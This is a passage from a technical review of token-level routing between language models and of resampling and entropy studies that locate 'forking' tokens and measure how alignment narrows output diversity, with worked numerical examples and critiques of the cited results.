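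CITER looks beyond the next token only in the third case, when neither model predicts the reference token. At these positions, 10% to 20% of the total, it generates a full response to check whether the small model's token leads to a correct answer. Compared with a version that always chose the small model in the third case, CITER used up to 42% less computation at the same accuracy. When the small model's token leads to a wrong answer, CITER assumes that the large model would have done better, without testing it.

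Zheng and colleagues paired Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2-72B on five sets of questions about common sense, science, psychology and mathematics. They measured efficiency by how much data the hardware moves per answer. They report in the results section that CITER matched Co-LLM's accuracy while moving up to 27% less data, or gained up to 17% in accuracy while moving the same amount. The introduction gives these figures as 30% and 25%. All four figures are the largest gaps between two curves, so the typical advantage is smaller.

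In *Token Level Routing Inference System for Edge Devices*, She, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a CITER router and a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a laptop, and the router could send tokens to a 32-billion-parameter model on a server. Sending about 7% of tokens to the server improved accuracy on common-sense questions by over 60%. The small model alone scored about 50%, so this must be a relative gain, to roughly 80%. Each call took about 0.9 seconds, and in a speed test 14 calls lengthened a response from 28 to 40 seconds. Frequent switching therefore slows generation when the two models run on different machines.

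### R2R and tokens that change the reasoning

Two models often choose different words for the same thought. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, short for "Roads to Rome", built a router that ignores such differences. It uses the large model only where the small model's token would change the reasoning. They label the training data as follows:

1. The large model writes an answer. The small model reads it and predicts each next token. Where the two models agree, the label is "small".
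2. Where they differ, the software substitutes the small model's token, and the large model continues from there to the end of the sentence.
3. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the new sentence with the original. If they express the same reasoning, the difference is neutral and the label is "small". If the meaning, logic or conclusion has changed, the token is divergent and the label is "large".

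For example, the difference between "let us" and "let's" is neutral. A divergent difference occurs in a problem that involves squaring 9,999, where the large model writes that the calculation is hard and proposes rewriting it, while the small model immediately gives a wrong result.

The researchers labelled 7.6 million tokens from answers to 2,094 questions.

| Type of question | Tokens that differ | Divergent tokens |
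|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| General questions | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

More than half of the differences were therefore only a matter of wording, at least within the sentence. The method misses any effect that appears after the sentence ends. Fu and colleagues considered continuing to the end of the answer, but judged that this would take too much compute and that such distant effects would be too hard for a router to learn. As a check, they used the labelling procedure itself to choose which model wrote each token on 17 competition problems that the large model had solved, and the combination solved 16.

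The labelling procedure is too slow for everyday use, so a network of 56 million parameters learns to predict the labels from the small model's outputs. The small model's uncertainty is a strong clue, since its entropy averaged 1.70 at divergent tokens and 0.45 elsewhere. The network also takes the proposed token and the small model's last hidden state as input.

Fu and colleagues tested R2R with two DeepSeek-R1-Distill reasoning models on competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 10% and the 32-billion-parameter model 50%. Combined through R2R, they reached 46%, with the large model writing only 11% to 15% of the tokens. A single 14-billion-parameter model scored 43%. On the mathematics problems, R2R generated tokens 2.8 times as fast as the large model.

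Training on divergent tokens improved the router's accuracy. R2R scored 55% on the mathematics problems, while a router trained to hand over every differing token scored 40%, despite using the large model slightly more often. R2R's router is still imprecise. It sent 12.4% of tokens to the large model on these problems, whereas only 2.8% of the mathematics tokens in the training data were divergent, so most of the tokens it hands over probably make no difference to the reasoning.

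R2R's labels distinguish differences in wording from differences in meaning, which a router for semantic diversity would also need to do. But R2R uses the labels to remove alternatives. If the small model wrote "Maine" where the large model had written "Yellowstone", the token would count as divergent, and the router would learn to restore "Yellowstone". A router for diversity would identify the same positions but keep "Maine" if the rest of the answer was good.

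### The limits of choosing among fixed models

*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) chooses between models by estimated value, without a trained router. Several aligned models each propose ten candidates for the next token. The method scores each candidate by estimating the reward the finished answer would earn if the model that proposed it continued from there, then subtracting a penalty for departing from a reference model. It writes the highest-scoring candidate.

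The researchers tested *Collab* in seven setups with dialogue and question-answering prompts. GPT-4 judged 50% to 74% of its answers at least as good as those of the comparison methods. Switching between two similar models worked poorly, so the gains depended on models with different strengths. The paper also reports higher "diversity", but this score measures how rarely phrases repeat within a single text. *Collab* always takes the highest-scoring candidate, which leaves little room for variety across answers.

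Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, argue that any router restricted to fixed models has a more basic limitation. They define the value of an unfinished text as the reward an ideal writer could still earn from that point. A router's total loss is the sum of the value lost at each token. If, after every possible text, at least one of the models would lose no more than Δ with its next token, a perfect router would lose at most TΔ over T tokens. For example, with Δ = 0.001, it would lose at most 0.2 over 200 tokens.

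This condition, called global coverage, is demanding because it applies to every possible text, including strange ones that arise only from switching. Xiong and colleagues prove that a more realistic condition, covering only texts that lead to good answers, is not enough. In their construction, exactly one sequence of model choices in the first half of the answer leads to a high reward. The available models cannot recover from a wrong choice, but an ideal writer could, so a router that relies only on the ideal writer's values rates all the choices equally. With two models and a 20-token answer, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of choices for the first ten tokens. No such router can guarantee an expected reward above 12 out of 20, even though a nearly perfect sequence exists.

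This worst-case result does not show that ordinary pairs of models fail this way, and it applies only to routers with that limited information. CITER's third case tests how the actual models finish an answer, which is information the theorem's router does not have. For a base and an aligned model, the practical risk is that the base model writes something that neither model can continue into a good answer, as in the recipe with endless herbs.

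FusionRoute's remedy is to let the router change the chosen model's predictions. The router is itself a language model, and the software adds its log-probabilities to those of the chosen expert:

log π_final = log π_router + log π_expert

Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and the software then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. If the expert gives Yellowstone 0.9 and Maine 0.1, and the router gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.18 and 0.08, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. The final distribution combines both models' probabilities, so FusionRoute is no longer a pure switch. The correction could also reduce variety. If both models give the same two places 0.7 and 0.3, the combined probabilities are 0.84 and 0.16.

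The router is trained in two stages. It first learns to predict text and to select an expert, but the selection training uses only positions where the experts' top tokens differ. It then learns its corrections from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These corrections change most where the chosen expert does not already favour the preferred answer.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each family had three experts, one for each skill.

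| Method | Llama-3 (8B) | Gemma-2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| *Collab* | 50.2 | 36.0 |
| Router's training applied to one model, no experts | 53.6 | 39.4 |
| FusionRoute | 56.6 | 42.6 |

FusionRoute had the highest average score, but the specialists often did better in their own subjects. The Llama mathematics expert scored 86% on GSM8K, while FusionRoute scored 82%. FusionRoute beat a single fine-tuned model by about 3 points, and it has to run both the router and an expert at every token.

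Removing the corrections lowered accuracy on nearly every test, which is consistent with the theory. However, the version without corrections also skipped the second stage of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrections. Even this version beat *Collab* on most tests, which suggests that learning to select an expert was more reliable than estimating values with an external reward model.

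### Why these routers do not aim at diversity

A reward for accuracy, like the rewards used in alignment, scores each answer on its own, so it doesn't train a router to produce varied answers. If the base model makes mistakes slightly more often than the aligned model, the router will learn to always use the aligned model. A reward for diversity would have to score the whole group of answers, because naming Maine adds variety when the other nine answers name Yellowstone but not when they also name Maine.

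Co-LLM's likelihood objective discourages variety less. Suppose the training answers name eight destinations equally often. A base model that gives each a probability of 1/8 has an average loss of 2.08 at this word, while an aligned model that gives Yellowstone 0.93 and the other seven 0.01 each has a loss of 4.04. Likelihood training would therefore teach the router to use the base model. If an aligned model had written the training answers and almost always named Yellowstone, the router would learn to use the aligned model instead. The objective also rewards matching varied wording as much as varied ideas. Co-LLM then decodes greedily, which discards any variety the router has learned to allow.

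Wang and colleagues give three reasons for not training a router for BACo. The first is that simple rules already produce large gains, which makes a trained router less urgent, though one could still be built. They did try prompting a language model to choose between the two models' candidate tokens, but it did worse than random choice, even with detailed instructions and worked examples.

Their second reason is that diversity has several dimensions, and training on several measures at once could create conflicting goals and become unstable. A developer could avoid this by choosing one measure, but the router would then inherit that measure's faults. For example, *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) warns that paraphrases of one approach can look diverse under token-level measures. The paper's training method involves no switching between models, but it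 shows that a reward can apply to a group of texts. It rewards a single model for both correctness and diversity across several parallel lines of reasoning.

The third reason is the amount of computation, since measuring diversity requires sampling several answers. Comparing both models at every position of a 200-token text, with ten answers each, would take 4,000 continuations. CITER needs a full continuation at only 10% to 20% of positions, or about 20 to 40 in a text of that length. Its shortcuts would not carry over easily to measuring diversity, because they rely on each model's top token. Where both models rank the same token first, R2R would label the position "small" without further checks, and FusionRoute would leave it out of its selection training, even if the aligned model had lost most of its variety there.

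No published router appears to be trained on group diversity to choose between a base and an aligned model at each token. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to this training objective in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, but their router picks one model for the whole query. They prompt the chosen model to list as many answers as possible. Their measure, diversity coverage, divides the sum of the distinct answers' quality scores by the highest possible score for a set of that size. It is unrelated to BACo's Coverage score.

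The trained router reached 26.3% on prompts from WildChat, compared with 23.8% for the best single model and 33.0% for a perfect choice on every query. Its advantage came from higher average quality, 3.6 compared with 3.0 for the best single model, since it produced fewer distinct answers out of 50 (38.1 on average, compared with 42.6). A single combined score was enough to train the router, but scoring 18 models on 1,000 prompts with 50 answers each takes 900,000 answers. This supports Wang and colleagues' worry about cost more than their worry about conflicting goals.

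In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught one model to imitate a hand-set router, so that no second model is needed during generation. They used BACo to generate 12,000 responses to writing prompts and put markers around the passages that came from the base model. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on these texts. The resulting model writes the markers itself, and they determine when it imitates the base model.

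With Llama-3.1-8B, the average dissimilarity between stories, measured with embeddings, was 0.458 for *CreativeInstruct*, 0.255 for BACo and 0.309 for the ordinary aligned model. But *CreativeInstruct* had the lowest semantic entropy, at 2.04, compared with 2.11 for BACo and 2.13 for the aligned model. Human raters found *CreativeInstruct*'s stories more creative than the aligned model's in 70.3% of comparisons. Automatic ratings of coherence and relevance were lower than the aligned model's for all five models tested, so some of the added variety came with a loss of quality. The paper gives only one score per model for BACo, although changing BACo's threshold can shift the balance between diversity and quality.

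The markers seem to help. When Sahu and colleagues trained on the same texts without them, coherence was lower for every model (2.98 instead of 3.82 out of 5 for Qwen2.5-7B). A model can evidently learn something useful from where a router switches, even when a fixed rule chose the switch points and the training didn't reward diversity.

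## Resampling studies of which uncertain tokens change the meaning

When a model is uncertain about the next word, the text that follows each candidate may recommend a different destination or the same one in different words. Uncertainty alone does not distinguish these cases, so researchers have the model continue the text many times from each candidate and compare the meanings of the continuations.

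### Forking paths analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, define a forking token as one that would greatly change the outcome of a text if another likely token replaced it. They look for such tokens in one finished answer at a time:

1. The model answers a question by greedy decoding.
2. At every position, the software lists up to ten of the model's most likely tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%.
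3. For each listed token, the model reads the answer up to that position plus the token, and writes 30 continuations.
4. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
5. The software weights these final answers by the probabilities of the text that led to them. The result is an outcome distribution for that position.

A statistical model then searches the sequence of outcome distributions for change points, where the distribution shifts abruptly.

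In the invented travel answer, the outcome distribution just before the model names a destination is 40% Yellowstone, 25% Maine, 20% Chicago and 15% Hawaii. Once the model has written "Yellowstone", nearly every continuation recommends Yellowstone. An earlier choice between "go to" and "visit" would not change this distribution, even if the model gave each option a probability of 0.5.

The size of a jump follows from the law of total probability. Let p be the probability of the token that the model wrote, o_t the outcome distribution before it, o_{t+1} the distribution after it, and o_alt the distribution over texts that contain some other token at that position. Then o_t = p × o_{t+1} + (1 − p) × o_alt, which rearranges to

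D(o_t, o_{t+1}) = (1 − p) × D(o_alt, o_{t+1})

D is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The jump is therefore the chance of writing something else, multiplied by how differently those other texts would end. It is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "Yellowstone" and 0.5 × 0 = 0 for "go to". An uncertainty trigger responds only to the chance of writing something else.

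### Forks in GPT-3.5's answers

Bigelow and colleagues analysed answers from an instruction-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Resampling each answer took about a million tokens.

| Task | What the model has to do | Answers with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
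| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% |
| GSM8K | Solve mathematics word problems | 27% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice knowledge questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts to answer a question | 32% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story that leads to one of two endings | 7% |

Some of these change points are unremarkable. In many LastLetter answers, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote the final answer. In one physics question from MMLU, the outcome was settled when the model wrote the digit 9, which had a 54% probability, compared with 29% for the digit 8.

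Other forks came earlier and affected the text that followed. In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967.

The most surprising fork was an opening bracket in a GSM8K problem. The model had written "weekly consumption" and could continue with "(" or "by". The most likely final answer was $3,528 after the bracket and $504 after "by". Since $3,528 is seven times $504, the bracket probably affected whether the model multiplied by the days in a week. Both answers were wrong. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely one at the start.

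*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives similar examples from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In three GSM8K problems, the model's preferred token was a comma, a full stop or "The", and each led to a solution that left out one of the quantities in the problem. Reducing the model's preference for common tokens changed the token chosen at that point and led to the right answer. The paper does not estimate how often such forks occur.

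By the formula above, a token that the model was nearly certain to write cannot cause a large jump. Yet Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the chance that it was a change point, and many of the most likely change points fell on high-probability tokens. Measurement error may explain some of these. With 30 continuations, the estimated frequency of an answer that comes up half the time has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Some changes also spread over several tokens, which makes them hard to locate.

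A second analysis estimated how often sampling an answer would never select an alternative token that sharply changed its likely outcome. The average ranged from 13% for MMLU to 33% for AQuA. Small risks at many positions add up in this measure, so a low figure doesn't mean that a few tokens decide the outcome. CoinFlip averaged 20% even though none of its answers had a change point.

### Estimating forks from fewer samples

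Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the variation along an answer is noise. On 100 MMLU questions, they drew 200 continuations for each likely token, at every position for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a reasoning model of the same size. With this many samples, the outcome distribution was flat or drifted slowly along most of the answer, and changed sharply only at a few forks. Much of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens in smaller samples is therefore noise. This makes switching easier, at least on questions of this kind, because a router would have few positions to find.

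The flat stretches also make it possible to reuse samples. The method first looks for change points in a small, noisy sample. Between change points, it pools the answer counts from neighbouring positions, giving nearer ones more weight. For Llama, with resampling at every fourth token, five smoothed samples per candidate token were about as accurate as 25 unsmoothed ones, and 30 were about as accurate as 100. Combining wider spacing with smoothing cut the total compute to about an eighth, with a small increase in error.

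Smoothing improved accuracy near moderate forks but not near larger ones, where a router would need the estimates most. On the 21 questions with jumps above 0.20, it was slightly less accurate than the raw data. Resampling only every 16 tokens mostly missed the forks. The method is still far too slow to run while a model is answering, so its most likely use is labelling training data for a router.

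### Entropy as a shortcut

Many researchers identify forks directly from entropy, which requires no resampling. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The paper calls this top 20% "forking tokens". The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which often introduce a new step. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

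Raising the temperature only at high-entropy positions gave much better accuracy than raising it only at other positions, which could produce nonsense. Lowering it at high-entropy positions did more harm than lowering it at other positions.

They then trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO, the reinforcement learning method from the token-swapping experiments, but updated the models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 answers per problem.

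| Base model | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Six mathematics tests, all tokens | Six mathematics tests, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens markedly reduced performance. When a model writes a token with probability p, the training signal for that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. Half of the tokens have an entropy below 0.01, which means that the top token has a probability above 99.8%, so they contribute almost nothing to training. This explains why discarding them does little harm, but not why the larger models improved. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that training on the uncertain tokens encourages the model to explore more solutions.

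After reinforcement learning, most of the uncertainty also stayed at the same positions. In answers from the trained 14B model, 86.7% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy were also in the top 20% for the base model, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The changes in entropy were mostly increases at positions that were already uncertain. An entropy trigger would therefore select similar positions before and after this kind of training. By contrast, Wang, Yu and colleagues expect supervised fine-tuning to reduce entropy at these tokens.

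These experiments show that high-entropy tokens matter as a group, but they do not test whether changing any particular token would lead to a different line of reasoning.

### Uncertain tokens that change only the phrasing

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classifies tokens by function, as either planning or execution. It takes phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, groups those with similar meanings, and keeps the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions. Typical phrases are "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". Any token inside a phrase from these groups counts as planning, and all other tokens count as execution.

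Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but they made up fewer than 10% of that group. The researchers say many of the other high-entropy tokens may reflect variations in phrasing or calculation that leave the overall approach unchanged.

The 10% figure probably understates how many uncertain tokens matter. The list of phrases is deliberately incomplete and covers only common ways of announcing a step. "Mia" would count as an execution token, although it determined the answer, and so would the name of a travel destination.

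Pang, Cao and Luo tested individual tokens by their consequences. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. Their detector works as follows:

1. The model answers by greedy decoding, and the software selects the five positions with the highest entropy.
2. At each position, the software replaces the token with each of the three most likely alternatives.
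3. The model writes ten continuations from each replacement, at a temperature of 0.7.
4. If more than half of the continuations from any one replacement reach a different final answer, the position is a fork.

At one position, the model was uncertain between "company" and "company's". An entropy rule would classify this position as a fork, although the two words mean nearly the same thing. A choice between "2024" and "2023" can be a real fork, because figures from different years refer to different facts. The "company" example is a single case, and Pang and colleagues do not report how often an entropy rule produces this error.

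The detector uses entropy to find positions where the formula's first factor may be large, then measures the second factor. It can remove false alarms, but it cannot find a fork outside the five most uncertain positions. It also ignores how likely each replacement is, so a position can count as a fork because of an alternative the model would almost never choose.

The words at forks depended on the training method. After supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, they included "different", "not" and "annual". After reinforcement learning alone, they were more often general connectives such as "but", "if" and "because".

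*Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) reports almost no relationship between a token's entropy and its importance. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlation between a token's entropy and the damage from removing it was less than 0.07 in absolute value.

Other results support using entropy, at least as one signal among several. *TIDE* (2026) scores tokens by combining entropy with a second measure of how far a token deviates. The combined score was better than chance, and better than the second measure alone, at identifying tokens that changed the outcome when resampled. Altering the 5% of tokens with the highest scores lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 points for a random 5%.

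*A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which can fill in a text's words in any order. The researchers tried each of the model's five most likely tokens at the positions they tested as possible forks. These tokens led to at least two different meanings at 44% of positions on GSM8K and 79% on MATH. Both rates are far above the 10% for planning tokens, but the test is looser, since one unusual option out of five is enough. How well entropy performs depends heavily on what counts as a change in meaning.

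### What an uncertainty trigger hands over

An uncertainty trigger will therefore select many tokens that affect only phrasing, along with the few that determine the meaning. Suppose it hands over the 30% of positions with the highest entropy in a 200-token answer, which is 60 positions. If the proportions for planning tokens hold, fewer than six of those handoffs would involve a planning phrase. Some of the others would change a fact or a calculation, and many would change only the wording.

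How much these extra handoffs harm quality depends on which model receives them. In Nudging, the aligned model chooses the phrasing, which does little harm. Under BACo's uncertainty rule, the base model chooses it, which adds lexical diversity but also creates more chances for mistakes. The swapping experiments showed that even ordinary words can affect accuracy in mathematics. Yang and colleagues found by resampling that new branches late in an answer can also lower accuracy.

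Lowering γ reduces the number of handoffs but misses some forks. At γ = 0.4, the trigger would not fire for the digit 9 in the physics question, because its probability was 54%. By the formula, even a token with probability 0.8 can shift the outcome distribution by up to 0.2. Raising γ enough to catch such tokens would also trigger handoffs on more synonyms.

The most uncertain positions may also lie close together. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) shows an answer whose four highest-entropy positions fall within one short passage. Forcing the positions apart helped, but measuring entropy over whole sentences worked better. The paper concludes that sentence-level entropy is better at finding decisions about meaning.

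Some methods try to filter out unimportant tokens. *TreeAdv* (2026), which branches at uncertain positions during training, never branches at whitespace, brackets or formatting symbols. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) notes that words such as "the" and "it" can have high entropy because the model gives probability to several sentence structures, and it branches only at tokens with both high entropy and a high attention score. Such filters probably remove many useless branches. But excluding brackets would also have removed the fork at "weekly consumption (", and BACo's rule of giving punctuation to the aligned model has the same weakness.

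Directly estimating the second factor would avoid this problem. Pang and colleagues' procedure requires up to 150 continuations per answer, which is practical for labelling examples but not for ordinary use. R2R creates its labels with a similar method that takes less computation because it follows each replacement only to the end of the sentence.

### Stories and other open-ended text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with one correct answer, where it is easy to tell whether the outcome has changed. StoryCloze appears to be the only token-by-token resampling test on stories. The model received an opening sentence and two possible last sentences, and wrote a five-sentence story ending with one of them. Only about two of the 30 stories had a change point. More often, the likely ending shifted gradually from one to the other as the story went on.

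If open-ended writing usually drifts in this way, letting the base model choose one or two words will rarely redirect it, and the base model may have to write longer passages. But this test is a poor guide to ordinary writing, because the model had only two endings to choose from and the analysis ignored everything else about the plot. Two stories with the same last sentence could have quite different events before it.

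*Echoes in AI* (2025) applies resampling to plot. It cuts a story off after each segment and has a model write several alternative continuations, to measure how distinctive the original continuation was. Because the segments are much longer than tokens, the method can show which plot developments a model keeps repeating, but not which word led to them.

For some prompts, resampling an aligned model may reveal no fork. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on requests such as "Think of a food". The instruction-tuned model concentrated on far fewer topics in every domain, and the researchers argue that it commits to a topic before writing its first token. In that case, resampling the aligned model at the word that names the food would change little, because nearly all its continuations name the same one. Only resampling the base model would reveal the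 fork, because its continuations name several foods.

In the same experiments, the instruction-tuned model became less certain about how to continue when the text opened on a topic it would not have chosen. Handoffs might have the same side effect, making an aligned model less certain after a base model introduces an unexpected idea.

To find the best handoff positions for open-ended text, researchers would need to take alternative tokens from the base model at each position, complete each answer with the switching scheme, and group the answers by meaning. No published study appears to have done this. Bigelow and colleagues suggest representing open-ended outcomes with embeddings, but embeddings also vary with wording. Even on HotpotQA, their analysis sometimes counted two phrasings of the same answer as different outcomes.

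## Measurements of how an aligned opening narrows the rest of a text

If an assistant-style opening leaves the base model fewer options, the text may lose variety in content even when the aligned model writes only the stylistic words. Yang and colleagues measured this kind of narrowing with a quantity they call the branching factor.

### The branching factor

The branching factor, B, is the effective number of plausible next tokens per step, averaged over a generation. For texts Y of N tokens, it is

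B = exp(H(Y) / N)

where H(Y) is the total entropy of the text. The exponential of H(Y) is the effective number of complete texts. A tree that splits into B equal branches at each of N steps has B^N endings, so B is the width of a regular tree with that many endings.

Suppose a model always writes three tokens: "Visit", one of eight equally likely destinations, and a full stop. The total entropy is ln 8, or 2.08, and the branching factor is exp(2.08/3) = 2. If the model then adds seven tokens that never vary, the branching factor drops to 1.23, although the model still chooses equally among eight destinations.

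The average also doesn't show where the branching happens. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one model has two possible tokens at each of two steps, and another has four at the first step and only one at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2. A single handoff could restore all of the second model's entropy but only half of the first's.

Computing the entropy over every possible text is infeasible, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For short answers, they computed the entropy at each step and averaged it over the answer's length. For long ones, they used −ln P(y)/N, where P(y) is the probability of the sampled answer and N is its length in tokens. This works because the surprise at each token, −ln p, equals the entropy on average, and the errors cancel out over many tokens. They recommend switching from the first method to the second at a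 length between 20 and 50 tokens.

The measurements used sampling at T = 1 with a nucleus of 0.9, and entropy was calculated after truncation. A position where the aligned model gives its top token a probability of 0.97 therefore counts as having exactly one option. Raw values also depend on how a model splits words into tokens, so the safest comparison is between a base model and its own aligned version.

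### The size of the drop

In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, alignment cut the branching factor about two- to fivefold overall. At the start of some outputs it fell tenfold, from about 12 to 1.2. The tasks included exam questions, news, stories and continuations of random strings. Alignment had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. The gap also depends on the sampling settings. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its aligned version.

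*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) repeated the measurement on newer models, using 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The table gives the branching factor before and after alignment.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.23 to 1.16 | 5.31 to 1.51 | 4.98 to 1.15 |
| Coding | 2.08 to 1.21 | 4.96 to 1.27 | 3.24 to 1.04 |
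| Sentence completion | 4.20 to 1.55 | 7.80 to 2.53 | 9.49 to 1.71 |
| Stories | 4.03 to 2.11 | 8.24 to 3.07 | 8.68 to 2.16 |

Eight of the twelve drops are between twofold and fivefold. Qwen3's mathematics result is the clearest exception, because its base model already had very few options.

Cheng and colleagues object that a per-token average ignores length. Aligned models tend to write longer answers, while base models often complete a story prompt as a short text. After alignment, Gemma's branching factor for stories fell by 75%, but the total entropy of its stories rose by 29% because they contained many more tokens, each adding a little entropy. The aligned model can therefore produce a larger effective number of different stories than the base model, although many may differ only in wording.

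### Two causes of narrowing

Branching usually declines as an answer gets longer, in both base and aligned models. It declines even when the prompt is a string of random tokens, which gives the model no topic to settle on. *Let it Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) connects this decline to an inequality from information theory, but no general law requires it. In the example above, entropy rises from 0 at "Visit" to 2.08 at the destination. Yang, Li and Holtzman describe the decline as an empirical tendency.

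To separate this tendency from the effect of alignment, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's text with random tokens, let the model continue, and compared its branching with that of an ordinary run at the same positions. In three pairs of base and aligned models, branching jumped after the random tokens and then generally fell again. The aligned models branched much less than the base models throughout and narrowed again faster. One aligned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had so little branching (1.1 to 1.4) that noise obscured the pattern.

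A model narrows its own options as it writes, with or without alignment, but an aligned model starts with fewer options and loses them faster early on. A handoff may also give the receiving model a word it would be unlikely to produce, but unlike random tokens, a word from another model usually makes sense.

A second experiment tested meaningful surprises. In one scenario, a robot must carry a fragile package along corridor B. The researchers added a message that either reported normal progress or said that a cart was blocking the corridor and the robot's grip was unstable. The bad news increased branching in the next part of the plan, especially for less aligned models, but the increase was sometimes close to zero for the most heavily aligned models. An unexpected idea from a base model may therefore do little to make a strongly aligned model's next sentences more varied.

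### Restarting an answer late

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model commits to a line of reasoning as its options narrow. They took answers to MMLU questions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, kept the text before the 25th or the 200th token, and sampled a new ending. Performance fell in both cases, but more sharply with the later restart. They conclude that late departures from the original path are more likely to go wrong, and recommend branching early.

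*Let it Calm* repeated the test on the same kind of model and also found that early branches did better. It scored them by majority vote over several answers, which suggests a different explanation. If a model writes a prefix and then samples a new ending under the same settings, the result is an ordinary sample from that model, so the average accuracy of single answers should be the same wherever the branch starts. A majority vote can still be less accurate for later branches, because answers with the same prefix share its mistakes.

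Suppose each answer is correct with probability 0.7. A majority vote over nine independent answers is then correct 90% of the time, but if all nine share a prefix that already determines the answer, the vote is correct only 70% of the time. The drop at token 200 is therefore good evidence that the text so far has largely determined the answer, but weak evidence that any single late branch is worse.

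Handing over late words in a switching scheme may therefore change little of substance. *Let it Calm* applies the same idea to temperature, setting it above 1 near the start of an answer and then lowering it. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, this generally increased the share of problems that small models solved within 16 attempts. The method leaves the very first tokens at T = 1 because models often begin with a stock phrase or repeat the question. An aligned model would write its opening in these same positions.

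### Branching when an aligned model supplies some words

To find out why aligned models branch so little, Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor under Nudging. They used Llama-3-70B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to supply words where the base model was uncertain. On the open-ended prompts of just-eval-instruct, the branching factor dropped quickly, and most of the inserted words came near the start. On MMLU, the drop was slower but still substantial.

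Yang and colleagues conclude that alignment promotes stylistic tokens such as "Sure", which lead into low-entropy paths that the base model already had, rather than fundamentally changing how the model writes. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation by the same lead author, adds that the aligned model was much smaller than the base model, so its own ability is unlikely to explain the effect.

Part of this conclusion is sound. Every token except the inserted words comes from the unchanged base model, so if that model has few options after an aligned word, alignment training did not create the narrow path. It is less certain how much of the measured drop reflects real narrowing, or whether style causes it.

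The first problem is how to count branching at the inserted words. Yang and colleagues state only that they computed it as in their earlier experiments, where a single model wrote each answer. With two models, there are several options:

- **Using the aligned model's entropy** replaces a high value with a low one at each inserted word.
- **Leaving out the inserted words** removes the positions where the base model was most uncertain.
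- **Using the base model's entropy** at every position would avoid both effects, and any drop would then come from the changed text.

The first two options would lower the average even if the inserted words had no influence on the rest of the answer. Suppose a 200-token answer has 20 uncertain positions with an entropy of 2.5 each and 180 others with an entropy of 0.3 each, which gives a branching factor of 1.68. If the aligned model writes the 20 uncertain words with an entropy of 0.2, the branching factor falls to 1.34. Leaving those words out of the average gives 1.35. In both cases, the base model's entropy at the other 180 positions is still 0.3.

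Later stretches with few insertions are a fairer test if they are compared with the base model alone at the same positions, because branching declines with length anyway. Even there, Nudging replaces the base model's token with the aligned model's wherever the base model is uncertain. A clean experiment would force a short aligned opening, let the base model write the rest, and measure only the base model's part.

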